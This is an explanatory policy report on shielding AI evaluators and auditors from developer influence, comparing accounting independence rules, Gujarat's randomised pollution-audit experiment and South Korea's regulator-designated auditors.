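# Institutional mechanisms for insulating AI evaluators from developer influence

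## How developers can influence evaluators

An AI evaluator is an organisation outside an AI company that tests the company's models or examines its safety practices. People who buy, insure or regulate AI systems want to know things they cannot easily find out for themselves, such as whether a model would help someone make a biological weapon or whether a company's advertised safeguards exist and work. The stakes are highest with frontier developers, the companies that train the most capable general-purpose models.

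*Who Can Evaluate AI Independently?* (Adan, Wiaterek et al., 2026) defines AI evaluation as the empirical assessment of models and systems to establish their capabilities, risks and safety properties. Common methods are red-teaming, in which testers attack a model to make it misbehave, and benchmarking, in which they score it on a fixed set of tasks. Frontier AI auditing is broader and covers the whole company. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler et al., 2026) defines it as verifying a developer's safety and security claims and judging its practices against relevant standards. Auditors need deep, non-public access to do this, including access to training processes, governance records and staff.

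Outside examiners of company accounts, ships and medical devices have long faced a conflict of interest. Under the client-pays model, the inspected party chooses and pays its inspector, so an inspector who finds fault may lose a customer. AI evaluators work under the same model, and their conflict is somewhat worse because they depend on the developer for more than money.

### What the developer controls

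An outside evaluation normally starts with the developer's consent. *Key Institutional Considerations for Designing Effective Independent Verification Organizations* (Kalkar, Chowdhury and colleagues, 2026) describes two routes, in which the developer either opts in to an outside test or commissions and pays for one. The developer sets the terms in both cases. All four authors work in AI evaluation and would gain from a larger market for it, so their account calls for some caution. Brundage and colleagues, who wrote *Frontier AI Auditing* and include staff of the evaluators METR and Apollo Research, have a similar stake. Still, the two accounts agree, and the basic facts are hard to dispute. Developers grant non-public access through one-off contracts whose terms outsiders rarely see, and Brundage and colleagues write that this gives developers substantial influence over the timing, scope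 and publication of the results.

A developer that picks its own evaluators can pass over those known for being harsh, or switch evaluators after an unfavorable report. In auditing, this is called opinion shopping. It puts pressure on evaluators even without bribes or threats, because those who want work can see which of their competitors get it.

Developers can also influence evaluators by controlling their access to models. A tester who can only type questions into a finished product learns less than one who can inspect the model's internal workings. Kalkar and colleagues cite reports that developers have limited the model details evaluators may see and have set deadlines too short for confident conclusions. Developers can also withdraw access they have granted. Adan and colleagues draw on earlier work about researchers who rely on industry infrastructure and feel pressure to avoid findings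 that might make them lose future access, even when nobody censors them. They also studied twelve African evaluation projects and the joint tests run by an international network of government AI safety institutes. In these cases, teams that designed an evaluation but didn't control the computing power, funding and model access it depended on never became more than partially independent.

A developer can pay an evaluator in fees or in kind, for instance with free credits for running the developer's models. Adan and colleagues treat a philanthropic grant as the evaluator's own resource for as long as it lasts, but a provider's credits as only partly so, because the provider can withdraw them.

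Finally, the developer often has a say over release. A contract may let it review a report before publication, cut passages, or stop the report altogether. Some of this control is reasonable, because reports can contain trade secrets or instructions for misuse, and evaluators make mistakes. Brundage and colleagues want companies to have a structured opportunity to correct factual errors. But the same review lets the developer ask for softer wording, and readers of the published version usually cannot tell whether anyone softened or withheld a bad result. This matters more now that some evaluators work inside the companies with employee-like access.

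### The accountants' code

Companies have paid their own auditors for generations, and the accounting profession has the most developed vocabulary for the dangers of this arrangement. That vocabulary comes from the International Ethics Standards Board for Accountants (IESBA), which says that more than 130 jurisdictions adopt, use or refer to its code of ethics. IESBA (2025) issued the current edition in October 2025, and the accountancy body ACCA (2026) publishes its text.

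The code divides independence into two parts. Independence of mind, or independence in fact, means reaching a conclusion free of influences that compromise professional judgement. Independence in appearance means avoiding circumstances so significant that a reasonable and informed outsider would probably conclude that someone's objectivity had suffered. An evaluator can have either without the other. For example, a tester who holds shares in the developer may be honest, but readers would still be right to discount the report.

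A "threat" is a circumstance that could bias judgement. There are five categories:

- Self-interest: a financial or other interest sways the accountant. Owning shares in the client is the plain case. Quoting a fee too low to pay for proper work is another.
- Self-review: the accountant has to judge something that the accountant or a colleague did earlier, as when a firm installs a financial system and then certifies that it works.
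- Advocacy: the accountant promotes the client's position so far that objectivity suffers, for example by lobbying for legislation on the client's behalf.
- Familiarity: a long or close relationship makes the accountant too sympathetic to the client or too ready to accept its work.
- Intimidation: real or perceived pressure deters the accountant from acting objectively. A client may threaten dismissal over a disagreement. The accountant may also feel pressed to agree because the client knows more about the subject, which must be a common experience for anyone testing a frontier model.

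Once an accountant has identified a threat, the code requires them to judge its seriousness with the "reasonable and informed third party" test. The accountant imagines an impartial person, not necessarily an accountant, who has the knowledge to understand the situation and weighs every relevant fact that the accountant knows or could reasonably be expected to know. If that person would probably conclude that the accountant still meets the profession's principles, the threat is at an "acceptable level" and work can continue.

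Otherwise the accountant must either remove the circumstance that creates the threat, for instance by selling the shares, or apply a safeguard that reduces the threat to an acceptable level. Safeguards include using a reviewer from outside the team, assigning separate staff to separate services, and having a second firm redo part of the work. Among its general examples of safeguards, ACCA's text lists only the second firm as a possible response to all five threats. If neither approach is enough, the accountant must decline or end the work.

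For "public interest entities", which include listed companies, the code bars an audit firm from selling any service that might lead it to audit its own work, regardless of safeguards. The firm may still advise on matters that come up during the audit, as long as it does not make management's decisions.

### Too much money from one client

Under IESBA's *Revisions to the Fee-related Provisions of the Code* (2021), fees that an audit client negotiates and pays always create a self-interest threat and may create an intimidation threat. If a client that is a public interest entity supplies more than 15 percent of an audit firm's total fees for two consecutive years, the firm must determine whether a review by an outside accountant before the second year's opinion comes out would be an adequate safeguard. If it would, the firm must arrange one. If the dependence lasts five consecutive years,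 the firm must step down as auditor.

An exception is allowed for compelling reasons of public interest, such as the lack of a viable alternative firm, if a regulator or professional body agrees and the outside reviews continue. For other audit clients, the threshold is 30 percent for five years, and crossing it requires an outside review but does not automatically require the firm to resign. Assurance work other than audits, where an accountant's evaluation of an AI model would most naturally fall, has no percentage threshold. Fees that depend on the result of the audit or assurance work are always prohibited.

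IESBA's *Basis for Conclusions* (2021) explains the reasoning. The board saw an inherent risk whenever the examined party directly pays the examiner. It wanted firms to notice this threat, but it did not want to abolish the arrangement, which users of accounts generally accept. It set the five-year limit because it thought dependence eventually becomes so persistent and fundamental that no safeguard can deal with it. Several commenters objected that if an outside review works in the second year, it should work in the sixth. Others said that small or specialised markets might have no other qualified firm, and a few thought the rule amounted to compulsory rotation of auditors. The board kept the limit and told those who objected to rotation that a firm could get back under the threshold by selling the client fewer other services.

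Little evidence supports either threshold, so a legislator who copied the 15 percent figure into an AI law would be adopting a convention. IESBA staff reported no specific evidence that called for revisiting that figure, which was already in the code, and conceded that the board's fact-finding had produced no empirical evidence on where the other threshold should lie.

Who pays the evaluator also matters less than one might expect. CPA Australia, a professional body that commented on the proposals, argued that dependence can threaten independence whether the money comes from the client, a related party or a regulator. For assurance work other than audits, the board's text similarly treats heavy dependence on one client's fees as a threat even when that client neither negotiates nor pays them. Routing a developer's money through a public fund would weaken the developer's influence over the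 evaluator but give some influence to whoever ran the fund.

### An invented evaluator

Suppose an evaluator earns $10 million a year, and one developer has supplied $4 million of that in each of the past three years. Two of the evaluator's staff came from the developer last year, and one of them still owns shares in it. Eighteen months ago the evaluator helped design the test the developer uses to decide whether a model could give dangerous help with biology. Now the developer wants the evaluator to report publicly on whether the developer's safety testing is adequate. During the work, a manager at the developer remarks that the company has not yet decided who will test its next model.

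The code does not bind this organisation, but the rules for auditing public interest entities are a fair standard for a report the public will rely on.

The threat from the shares is the easiest to remove, because the employee can sell them. The two former employees create a familiarity threat, which the evaluator can reduce by keeping them off the team and having someone with no tie to the developer review the work. However, the team would then lose the evaluator's staff who probably best understand the developer's systems. The manager's remark is an intimidation threat, even if the manager meant nothing by it. A second organisation could repeat the most important tests, so that one evaluator is not alone in reporting bad results.

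The revenue limit is harder to meet. The evaluator should have had an outside reviewer since the second year, and it has two more years to bring the developer's share of its revenue below 15 percent before it must leave. If the developer's fees stay at $4 million, total revenue has to grow to about $26.7 million. If other income stays at $6 million, the developer's fees have to fall to about $1.06 million. The limit is also a particular problem in AI, because an evaluator funded entirely by equal fees from frontier developers would need seven of them as clients, and there may not be seven willing to buy.

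No safeguard is enough to let the evaluator review the biology test, because it would be judging its own design. Under the strict rule, it has to withdraw from at least that part. If the verdict on the developer's testing as a whole depends on the biology test, the evaluator should decline the report as commissioned. It could accept a narrower report and leave the biology test to someone else.

The accountant must also weigh the combined effect of several threats. Even if each threat had been addressed separately, an informed outsider who heard all of these facts together would probably distrust the report.

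### Where the framework runs out

The evaluator makes every judgement in that example. The reasonable third party is imaginary, and the evaluator imagining it has a stake in the answer. The IESBA staff paper *Proportionality of the IESBA Code* (2026) presents the test as a way for accountants to assess their own conclusions impartially. It may work that way for many of them, but the board itself expects that firms will often find the threat from client-paid fees acceptable, and the code includes a warning that unconscious bias affects this sort of assessment.

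The board's confidence has some basis in accounting. The code lists conditions that affect how serious a threat is, including training requirements, complaint systems, a duty to report breaches, and monitoring and discipline by a regulator or professional body. AI evaluation has little of this. Kalkar and colleagues describe its standard-setters, accreditation bodies and adjudicators as nascent, and the first licensing laws are only now appearing. Most AI evaluators have no licence, so they can't lose the right to practise for allowing a serious conflict of interest, as an accountant can.

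The International Ethics Standards Board for Accountants has extended its framework beyond accountants. Its new provisions for those who check companies' sustainability reports, which take effect on 15 December 2026, also cover practitioners from outside the profession. Someone could write similar provisions for AI evaluators, but a body with the power to enforce them would still be needed.

Withdrawal, the evaluator's last resort, also puts less pressure on the client in AI than in financial auditing. A listed company needs an audit, so when its auditor resigns it has to find another and explain the change. In most places, a developer whose evaluator resigns can still release the model. The evaluator loses its fee, and the developer may not have wanted the report anyway. A code of conduct for evaluators also does not address developers who withhold access or keep the findings unpublished.

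### When candour pays

Suppose the evaluator has found something serious and can either report it plainly or tone it down. Plain reporting carries a chance *p* of losing the client, whose future work is worth *V*. Toning it down carries a chance *q* that someone exposes the softened report, at a penalty *F*, which includes fines, damages and the loss of other customers. Candour pays when

*p* × *V* < *q* × *F*

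The hypothetical evaluator described earlier keeps a quarter of the developer's $4 million a year as profit and hopes for three more years of work, so *V* is $3 million. If a candid report has a 30 percent chance of losing the client, its expected cost is $900,000. If a softened report has a 5 percent chance of being exposed, with a penalty of $5 million, its expected cost is $250,000. The evaluator is therefore $650,000 better off if it softens the report.

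This crude model assumes that a softened report is certain to keep the client. It also leaves out conscience, a serious omission because many people enter the field out of worry about AI. And it makes the choice look more deliberate than it usually is, since a tester can come to interpret ambiguous data favourably without calculating anything. Still, there is some reason to think that 5 percent is not too low. To expose a softened report, somebody has to repeat the test, and outsiders often lack the access to do so. Developers also change their systems constantly, so the tested version may be gone by the time anyone checks, and Brundage and colleagues warn that an accurate conclusion can become misleading within days or weeks.

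*V* includes future access as well as future fees. An evaluator that takes no payment from developers and relies on grants still needs access to their models to get its next grant.

Governments and industries have tried a range of mechanisms to change these terms from outside, without relying on the evaluator's opinion of itself.

| Mechanism | How it works | Main effect | Where it has a record |
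|---|---|---|---|
| Assignment | A regulator, an intermediary or a lottery picks the evaluator | Lowers *p* | Pollution audits in Gujarat; company accounts in South Korea |
| Pooled payment | Evaluators receive their fees from a common fund | Lowers *p* | Gujarat |
| Rotation | The law limits how many years one firm may serve the same client | Lowers *V* as the end approaches | Company accounts in Italy and the European Union |
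| Ban on advisory work | The evaluator may not sell the client other services | Lowers *V* | Company accounts in the United States |
| Joint audit | Two independent firms share the work and both sign | Raises *q* | Company accounts in France and Denmark |
| Accreditation and inspection | An authority admits evaluators and rechecks their work | Raises *q*, and *F* if it can expel them | Company accounts in the United States |
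| Liability | People whom a careless certificate harms can sue the certifier | Raises *F* | Breast implants in Europe |
| Protected publication | Law or contract lets the evaluator publish without the developer's consent | Raises *q*, because others can check the findings | Contracts between AI developers and evaluators |

With the numbers above, assignment is enough by itself if it cuts the chance of losing the client from 30 percent to 5 percent, because candour then costs $150,000. Inspection is enough if it raises the chance of exposure to 20 percent, because softening then costs $1 million. Rotation is less reliable. With one year of work left, *V* is $1 million and candour still costs $300,000, slightly more than softening. The threat disappears only when no further work is at stake.

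Weak measures can work in combination even when each would fail alone. Suppose half of *V* is profit from advice. Banning advisory work lowers the cost of candour to $450,000, still more than the $250,000 cost of softening. Doubling the chance of exposure to 10 percent raises the cost of softening to $500,000, still less than the $900,000 cost of candour without the ban. With both measures, candour costs $50,000 less than softening.

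Protected publication fits the inequality only in part, because it also determines whether a frank report reaches anyone besides the developer. Brundage and colleagues propose two other measures that fall partly or wholly outside the inequality. Mandatory disclosure of financial ties helps readers discount a report, and cooling-off periods for people who move between developers and auditors address familiarity more than money.

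Unless an evaluator carries insurance, liability can deter it only up to the value of the firm, because a court cannot collect money the firm does not have. In the example, raising *F* from $5 million to $20 million would be enough in theory, but the evaluator takes in $10 million a year and may not have $20 million to pay.

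## Gujarat: auditors assigned at random and paid from a pool

Pollution audits in the Indian state of Gujarat provide some of the strongest evidence that inspectors report differently when those they inspect no longer choose and pay them. In 2009 and 2010, four economists and the state's pollution regulator ran a randomised experiment on several hundred factories. They left about half under the client-pays model and assigned auditors to the rest. *Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2013) reports the results.

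### The audits that plants bought

Gujarat's High Court created the audit scheme in 1996 because government inspections were failing to control pollution. Each plant with high pollution potential had to hire a private audit firm every year. The firm visited for about a day in each of three seasons, measured pollutants in the plant's wastewater and chimney gases, and sent its report to the plant and to the regulator, the Gujarat Pollution Control Board.

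On paper, the scheme already had several of the protections in the table above. Audit teams needed technical qualifications and had to renew their certification with the board every two years. No firm could audit the same plant for more than three years in a row, and a firm that filed false reports could lose its certificate.

Plants could still buy the report they wanted. Auditors and plants told the researchers that one could cost as little as 10,000 rupees, about $200. Plants that stayed in the old system during the experiment reported paying 24,000 rupees on average. A proper audit of a textile factory, the most common type of plant in the study, cost roughly 40,000. At those prices, many auditors cannot have taken all the required measurements. The board considered the reports unreliable and hardly used them. Nobody checked the auditors' readings, so the scheme is weak evidence against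 certification and rotation in general, but it shows how little they can achieve when the client still picks and pays the auditor.

### What the researchers changed

The researchers began with 633 small and medium-sized plants in the regions of Ahmedabad and Surat, the state's two largest cities, and randomly put half of them in the treatment group. After they removed plants that turned out not to fall under the audit rules, 473 remained, 233 of them in the treatment group. The treatment had four parts:

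- The researchers drew each plant's auditor at random, and the plant had to use that auditor.
- Auditors received a flat fee of 45,000 rupees (about $900) per plant from a central pool. The fee covered the average cost of doing the work, plus a small margin.
- Staff from independent engineering colleges re-measured a random 20 percent of the auditors' readings. They arrived unannounced, usually within a couple of weeks, and tested for the same pollutants at the same places. The researchers call these visits backchecks. Auditors knew the odds of a backcheck but not which plants would get one.
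- In the second year, auditors' pay depended on how closely their readings matched the backchecks. The most accurate half received 52,500 rupees per audit, the next quarter 40,000 and the least accurate quarter 35,000, so the average fee stayed the same.

In the earlier inequality, random assignment and pooled pay lowered *p*, the chance of losing the client, and backchecks raised *q*, the chance of exposure. The inequality has no term for the bonus, which rewarded honest reporting directly.

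The researchers raised the pool's money themselves, so the experiment did not test whether plants would accept a levy to pay for auditors they could not choose.

### What the auditors reported, and what the plants emitted

The researchers also needed backchecks at plants in the control group to measure dishonesty under the old system. Near the end of the second year, they had the same colleges backcheck a sample of these plants, without warning the auditors that this might happen.

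The legal limit for dust from boiler chimneys was 150 milligrams per cubic metre. Auditors in the control group reported that 93 percent of plants met it, but the backchecks found that 59 percent exceeded it. Most of the auditors' readings fell in a narrow band just below the limit, low enough to pass but not so low as to look suspicious. The backcheck readings did not cluster there, as they would have if plants had been controlling their emissions just well enough to pass.

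| | Old system | Reformed system |
|---|---|---|
| Auditors' dust readings between 75 and 100 percent of the limit | 73% | 39% |
| Backcheck dust readings in the same band | 19% | 14% |
| Readings falsely reported as within the limit, all pollutants | 29% | about 5% |

The last row is the main result. The treatment cut false reports of compliance by about 80 percent, though it did not end them.

In the first year, 9 of 42 audit firms worked in both the treatment and control groups at once, and in the second year 15 of 34 did. Duflo and colleagues found that, within these firms, a reading from a treatment plant was 18 percentage points less likely to show compliance than one from a control plant. The same firms reported differently depending on who had hired them, so the treatment did more than attract honest firms. A reputation for honesty earned under one arrangement may therefore not carry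 over to another. A stricter comparison, which used only readings with a matching backcheck, found a difference in the same direction, but the sample was much smaller and the result could have been due to chance.

The plants also polluted less. About six months after the last audits, a separate survey found that average pollution was 0.21 standard deviations lower in the treatment group (a standard deviation measures how widely readings vary). This result is less secure than the one on reporting. Most of the reduction was in water pollution, and the fall in air pollution was too small to distinguish from zero. A good deal of the estimated effect also comes from a few extremely dirty control plants, and it shrank to 0.11 when the researchers capped the top 1 percent of readings. *Strengthening third-party audits to reduce pollution*, a case study from J-PAL, the economists' research network,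 gives the reduction as 28 percent for air and water pollutants. That percentage does not appear in the journal article, whose figures are safer to use.

Nearly all of the improvement came from the dirtiest plants, and the share of readings within the legal limits barely rose. Accurate reports seem to have changed behaviour where a plant had reason to fear them. According to the board's own records, it threatened closure or cut off power less than 10 percent of the time when its inspectors found a plant slightly over a limit, but more than 70 percent of the time when a reading was more than ten times the limit.

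The researchers tentatively estimate the gross cost of the reform at about $1,300 per plant and the benefit from lower pollution at about $7,300. The estimate includes only part of what the plants spent on reducing pollution.

### Which part did the work?

The experiment cannot show which parts of the package mattered, because every treatment plant got all of them. No group had, for example, random assignment without backchecks. Testing each part separately would have required many more plants. The researchers also doubted that some parts would work alone. If plants still chose their auditors, a reputation for leniency would stay valuable even with backchecks. If auditors got higher pay without backchecks, they could keep the money or pass some of it back to the plant.

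The accuracy bonus started a year after the other changes, which helps separate its effect from theirs. Auditors reported more pollution at treatment plants than at control plants from the start of the first year, so random assignment, pooled pay and backchecks had some effect without the bonus. Reported pollution at treatment plants then fell gradually, probably because the plants were cleaning up. When the bonus began, reported pollution there jumped by about 0.26 standard deviations relative to that trend, while the control group stayed flat. Since the plants are unlikely to have suddenly become dirtier, Duflo and colleagues conclude that the bonus made auditors more truthful.

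They are probably right, but other things changed at the same time. The researchers drew a new allocation of auditors for the second year, and the number of firms working in the treatment group rose from 18 to 27. They also showed auditors how the accuracy formula scored their first-year readings. This gave any auditor who had doubted that anyone would use the backchecks good reason to take them seriously, even without a bonus.

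There is also tentative evidence that backchecks improve accuracy on their own. In the control group, where clients still chose and paid their auditors, audit firms became more accurate after a backcheck at a plant they had audited, apparently because they realised it could happen again.

Higher pay alone seems the least plausible explanation. The treatment fee was 21,000 rupees above the control group's average price, but the researchers estimate that actually doing the work cost an extra 26,000. An average auditor who switched from inventing readings to taking them would have earned slightly less.

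### After the experiment

The board approved changes to its audit scheme in 2012 and issued a revised version in January 2015, according to *Using evidence to improve pollution regulation in India*, a summary by 3ie, which helped fund the study. Under the new scheme, auditors were assigned at random and paid a predetermined fee, and academic auditors rechecked their work, but 3ie does not mention an accuracy bonus. J-PAL adds that software has assigned the auditors since March 2015, so neither auditors nor officials can influence the assignments, and that plants now pay the fixed cost. Simpliance's *Gujarat Pollution Control Board (GPCB) Issues Office Orders* (2020) shows that the board was still assigning auditors at random that year.

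Later evidence on the quality of the reports is discouraging. India's national auditor, the Comptroller and Auditor General (CAG), reviewed 26 of them from 2017 to 2019. In *Other important issues*, a chapter of its 2022 report on air pollution in Gujarat, CAG found that the auditors' air readings did not match those from the board's inspections or from continuous monitors. Only six reports estimated a plant's total emissions, and five of those estimates were wrong. The board had not raised the missing data with the auditors, and the public could not see the reports.

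CAG did not test random assignment. It had no comparison group, and its sample included power stations and refineries, while the experiment covered smaller plants. Readings taken honestly on different days can also disagree. But someone has to follow up when they do, and the board was poorly placed to do so. CAG also found that the state had abolished 223 of the board's 728 posts in 2018, although the number of industrial permits the board supervised had more than tripled in about twelve years. Duflo and colleagues had warned that the experiment's effects might fade over time, for instance if the people doing the backchecks began to collude with auditors, and neglect could have the same result.

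The Indian government published national Environment Audit Rules in August 2025. *The Environment Audit Rules, 2025*, an analysis by two law students published by Law and Other Things, notes that the rules require random selection of auditors but not publication of their reports, and that a government official's findings prevail over an auditor's when the two conflict. Policy Circle's *Environment Audit Rules 2025* argues that the system will still need pooled fees and repeat audits by regulators, so India may end up with only part of what worked in Gujarat. The system has also been slow to start. The National Productivity Council was appointed to run it in March 2026, according to the council's *About Environment Audit Designated Agency*, and in late May was still telling would-be auditors that application forms would be available soon.

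### Re-measuring an AI model

A regulator could assign evaluators and pay them from a pool for almost any kind of AI evaluation, as South Korea's regulator has assigned auditors for company accounts. Backchecks suit fewer kinds of evaluation because they require a quantity that a second party can measure again by the same method and at low cost.

A fixed set of test questions run on a stored version of a model meets this condition, because a second organisation can put the same questions to the same version and score the answers by the same rules. In one way this is easier than checking a factory, because the stored model stays the same while a factory's emissions change from day to day. The model's answers usually vary somewhat between runs, but statisticians can calculate how much variation to expect. Suppose an evaluator reports that a model gave dangerous help on 2 percent of 1,000 prompts,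 and a backcheck finds 5 percent. If the answers are independent, chance would produce a gap that large less than once in a thousand times. With only 100 prompts, chance could easily produce the same gap.

A second organisation can repeat the test only if the first evaluator records its settings in detail, including the instructions, the tools the model could use and the number of attempts it got, because any of these can change the score. The developer also has to keep the tested version and let the second organisation use it. Gujarat's regulator could require access to a factory, but most AI evaluators depend on the developer's consent. The second test should be unannounced. Auditors in Gujarat scheduled their visits in advance, which gave plants a chance to run their filters for the visit. A developer that hosts the model itself could substitute a more cautious version if it knew a test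 was coming. The questions must also stay secret, which becomes harder with every organisation that handles them.

Even if a second evaluator's score matched the first's exactly, that would show only that the first evaluator reported the score honestly. Auditors in Gujarat measured the pollution that the law limited. A score on biology questions, however, is a proxy for whether a model would help someone make a weapon, so two evaluators can agree on the score and both be wrong about the danger.

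Backchecks work less well for open-ended probing, in which experts spend days or weeks looking for ways to make a model misbehave. If the first team reports a way around the model's safeguards, anyone with access can test it. Checking a report that the team found nothing serious would require repeating the whole search, and a new discovery would not prove that the first team had hidden anything, because two honest and skilled teams often find different problems. This is a serious limitation because an evaluator under pressure from a developer is more likely to leave a problem out than to invent one. A second party could instead read the full record of the first team's sessions and check whether the team left anything important out of its report. That takes much less work than a new search, although it cannot reveal attacks that the team chose not to try.

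Judgements about safety practices are even harder to check. A second evaluator can confirm that a developer has a written procedure for halting a dangerous release, or count how often staff followed it. But whether the procedure is adequate is a matter of opinion, and having a second evaluator assess it may cost as much as the original assessment.

The accuracy bonus has the same limits as the backchecks, because an evaluator's pay can depend on accuracy only where somebody can measure it. Gujarat's auditors mostly took standard readings, so a bonus for accurate readings covered most of what mattered in their work. In AI, a bonus for reproducible scores could do some harm by encouraging evaluators to spend more time on fixed tests and less on open-ended probing, which may be where they would find the most serious problems.

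## South Korea: auditors chosen by the regulator

South Korea assigns auditors on a much larger scale than Gujarat. A listed company there may choose its own auditor for six consecutive years, then must accept one named by the financial regulator for the next three. The main purpose is to keep companies and auditors from colluding. But a company that can shop for opinions doesn't need to collude, because it can look for an auditor who already agrees with it.

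### Evidence that companies shop

Opinion shopping is hard to observe, because nobody sees the opinion that a dismissed auditor would have given. Early studies compared companies' opinions before and after a change of auditor, and found little sign that changing helped. But a failing company may get a bad opinion from any auditor, and a company can also shop by keeping a lenient auditor. To deal with both problems, *Do companies successfully engage in opinion-shopping?* (Lennox, 2000) used a statistical model to estimate each UK company's risk of an unfavourable opinion if it kept its auditor and if it hired a new one. It then checked whether companies tended to take the option with the lower risk.

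Suppose the model estimates the risk at 40 percent with the present auditor and 25 percent with a new one. If companies in this position switch auditors more often than companies with nothing to gain, they are probably shopping. Lennox concluded that UK companies successfully shopped for auditors.

Lennox (2002), in *Opinion Shopping and Audit Committees*, applied the method to American companies and estimated that opinion shopping motivated 17 percent of auditor dismissals from 1996 to 1998. These dismissals came significantly later in the reporting period than others, as one would expect if companies were reacting to bad news from the audit. The estimate depends on predicting opinions that no auditor wrote, and it attributes most dismissals to other causes.

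Companies may also be able to shop within an audit firm by getting it to replace the partner who leads the audit. *Opinion-shopping* (Garcia Osma, Gill-de-Albornoz Noguer and colleagues, 2022) found that Spanish companies shopped successfully between firms but not between partners, although earlier research had found shopping between partners in China. Companies also shopped more for clean opinions on their internal controls when investors were enthusiastic, according to a study summarised in the American Accounting Association's *Investor Sentiment and Audit Opinion Shopping*.

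A regulator can make it harder for companies to shop for auditors without choosing the auditors itself. In April, China Daily (2026) reported on a new Hong Kong rule that treats an auditor's resignation under company pressure as a dismissal, which requires a shareholder vote. South Korea went much further by having its regulator choose auditors.

### Six years of choice, then three of designation

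The reform followed a 2015 scandal at Daewoo Shipbuilding & Marine Engineering. The company's auditor, Anjin, had overlooked an accounting fraud of 5.7 trillion won, or about $5 billion, according to Asia Economy's *Auditor Designation System Undergoes Overhaul After 4 Years*. A revised External Audit Act took effect in November 2018, and the first auditors named under the six-plus-three cycle began work in 2020.

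Koreans call this periodic designation. The regulator also designates auditors at its discretion, without waiting six years, when a company is about to list its shares or shows signs of trouble. Asia Economy's *FSS Issues Advance Notification of Auditor Designations to 1,230 Companies* (2025) reports that the regulator named auditors for 1,230 companies for the 2026 financial year, 506 under the periodic system and 724 at its discretion. Of the 368 new discretionary cases, 202 were companies preparing to list and 78 had failed financial tests, for example by making operating losses three years in a row.

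The matching takes place every autumn:

1. Companies send the regulator the data it needs. In 2026 about 2,700 companies had until 15 September, according to Edaily's *금감원, 감사인 지정자료 제출 안내…2700여곳 대상* (2026), a report in a Korean business daily.
2. The regulator sorts audit firms into groups by their capacity, audit quality and ability to pay damages. Each group may receive companies only of certain sizes. Samil PwC's *GAAS* (2026), a newsletter from one of the country's large audit firms, describes this grouping.
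3. The regulator tells each company which firm it has provisionally chosen. For the 2026 financial year it did so on 17 October 2025, and companies and auditors had two weeks to object or ask for a different match.
4. The regulator confirms the match, on 12 November in that round, and the two sides have two weeks to sign a contract.

Unlike in the Gujarat experiment, the company still pays its auditor directly. It has to agree on hours and fees with a firm it cannot easily refuse, so designation shifts a good deal of bargaining power from the company to the auditor.

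In the earlier inequality, designation brings *p*, the chance that an auditor will lose its client by being candid, close to zero for three years. It does not directly affect *p* in the six free years, but it may raise *q* in those years, because an auditor who goes along with doubtful accounting knows that an auditor the company did not choose will eventually examine the same books. In February 2024, Asia Economy's *Conflicts Arise Over Periodic Auditor Appointment System* reported that speakers at a roundtable described frequent disagreements between outgoing and incoming auditors.

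### Exemptions and second thoughts

Companies wanted the government to abolish the system. The accounting profession, which had lobbied for it, offered a compromise: companies would choose their own auditors for nine years instead of six, or have them designated for two years instead of three. In 2023 the Financial Services Commission, which sets the policy, kept the existing cycle. Asia Economy's *Periodic Auditor Appointment System '6+3' Remains Unchanged After Surgery* gives a lack of research as the first reason. The commission also planned a neutral body to mediate disputes, which Asia Economy reported could lead to the cancellation of a designation if an auditor abused its position.

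It also created a three-year exemption, to run from 2025 to 2027, for companies with strong internal oversight. According to Asia Economy's *'Periodic Designation System' Grace Period Criteria Revealed... 35-40 Sites Likely to Pass*, a company needs 800 out of 1,000 points to qualify. It can earn up to 300 points for the independence of its audit function, 250 for the staff who support its audit committee, 200 for the committee's expertise, 150 for choosing auditors openly and 100 for its own efforts. Officials expected 35 to 40 of about 750 eligible companies to pass without changing anything.

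In February 2026, however, the regulator announced plans that would mostly tighten the rules. Audit hours and fees had been falling, and it feared that auditors who bid too low would do too little work to catch fraud. Under the plans, as Samil PwC describes them, the regulator could punish skimped audits by inspecting the companies and auditors involved or by designating an auditor. It also intended to extend discretionary designation to large unlisted companies after serious embezzlement or repeated changes of controlling shareholder. Good audit firms would become eligible for larger clients.

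The system may not continue in its present form. The regulator will review it from the ground up starting in 2027, according to Edaily's *주기적 지정감사제 원점 재검토 앞두고…금융위, 저가 수임 감리 착수* (30 November 2026).

### Did audits get better?

The most favourable evidence comes from a form of designation used long before the reform, in which the regulator named auditors for companies it considered likely to manipulate their accounts. In 2009 Jeong-Bon Kim and Cheong Yi found that companies with designated auditors had lower discretionary accruals than companies that chose their own. Discretionary accruals are the part of reported profit that comes from accounting estimates rather than cash and that a statistical model cannot explain by the company's business. Low values suggest that managers are not inflating profits. However, the regulator had singled these companies out, and they may have behaved better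 simply because they knew it was watching.

The evidence on the periodic system is weaker. The Financial Services Commission's *FSC Plans to Improve Accounting Rules to Enhance Transparency and Stability* (2023) stated that experts generally credited the reform with making accounts more transparent. But the reform also introduced audits of companies' internal controls and standard audit hours, so a general improvement is weak evidence of designation's own effect. Edaily now reports that fees have risen sharply, while studies have not confirmed that audits improved.

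The Korean Accounting Association found no difference in audit quality between companies that chose their own auditors for six years and those that did so for nine, according to Asia Economy's *Accounting Association Also Raises Need to Ease Designated Audit*. The association concluded that companies could safely have nine years. This finding is a reason to doubt the exact length of the cycle, but it isn't a comparison of designated auditors with chosen ones. The association also found that, under discretionary designation, companies with three designated years did not have the highest audit quality.

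These null results are weak evidence that designated auditors are as lenient as chosen ones. Duflo and colleagues could check an auditor's report by measuring the factory's emissions again, but researchers in Korea must infer audit quality from indirect signs such as accruals, which also depend on the company's business and managers. Designation may also make auditors more independent but less well informed, and the two effects may cancel out.

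Companies complain that designated auditors are badly informed. Designated auditors serve three-year terms, and one speaker at the 2024 roundtable said that an auditor needs one to two years just to understand a large company. Another said that an online platform is harder to understand than a retailer, yet auditors get the same three years for both. Speakers, whom the newspaper did not identify with particular remarks, also described small companies caught between two auditors who disagreed, and executives who resented being treated like criminals. But one recalled that before the reform, auditors could not refuse a client's accounting requests.

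Cost was the main complaint, but designation was only partly to blame, because internal-control audits and standard hours also raised fees. *Does excellence in corporate governance restrain audit fee* examined companies that had designated auditors from 2020 to 2022 and could choose again in 2023, and found significant fee discounts immediately afterwards. The designated auditors may have been overcharging, or the new ones may have bid low to win the work and then cut their hours. The regulator evidently worries about the second possibility.

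### The board that Congress did not create

The United States came close to assigning credit rating agencies after the 2008 financial crisis. A bank that turned loans into securities paid an agency to rate the securities, and investors relied on the rating. Kalkar and colleagues write that if one agency refused to give the top grade, the bank would go to another that would give it.

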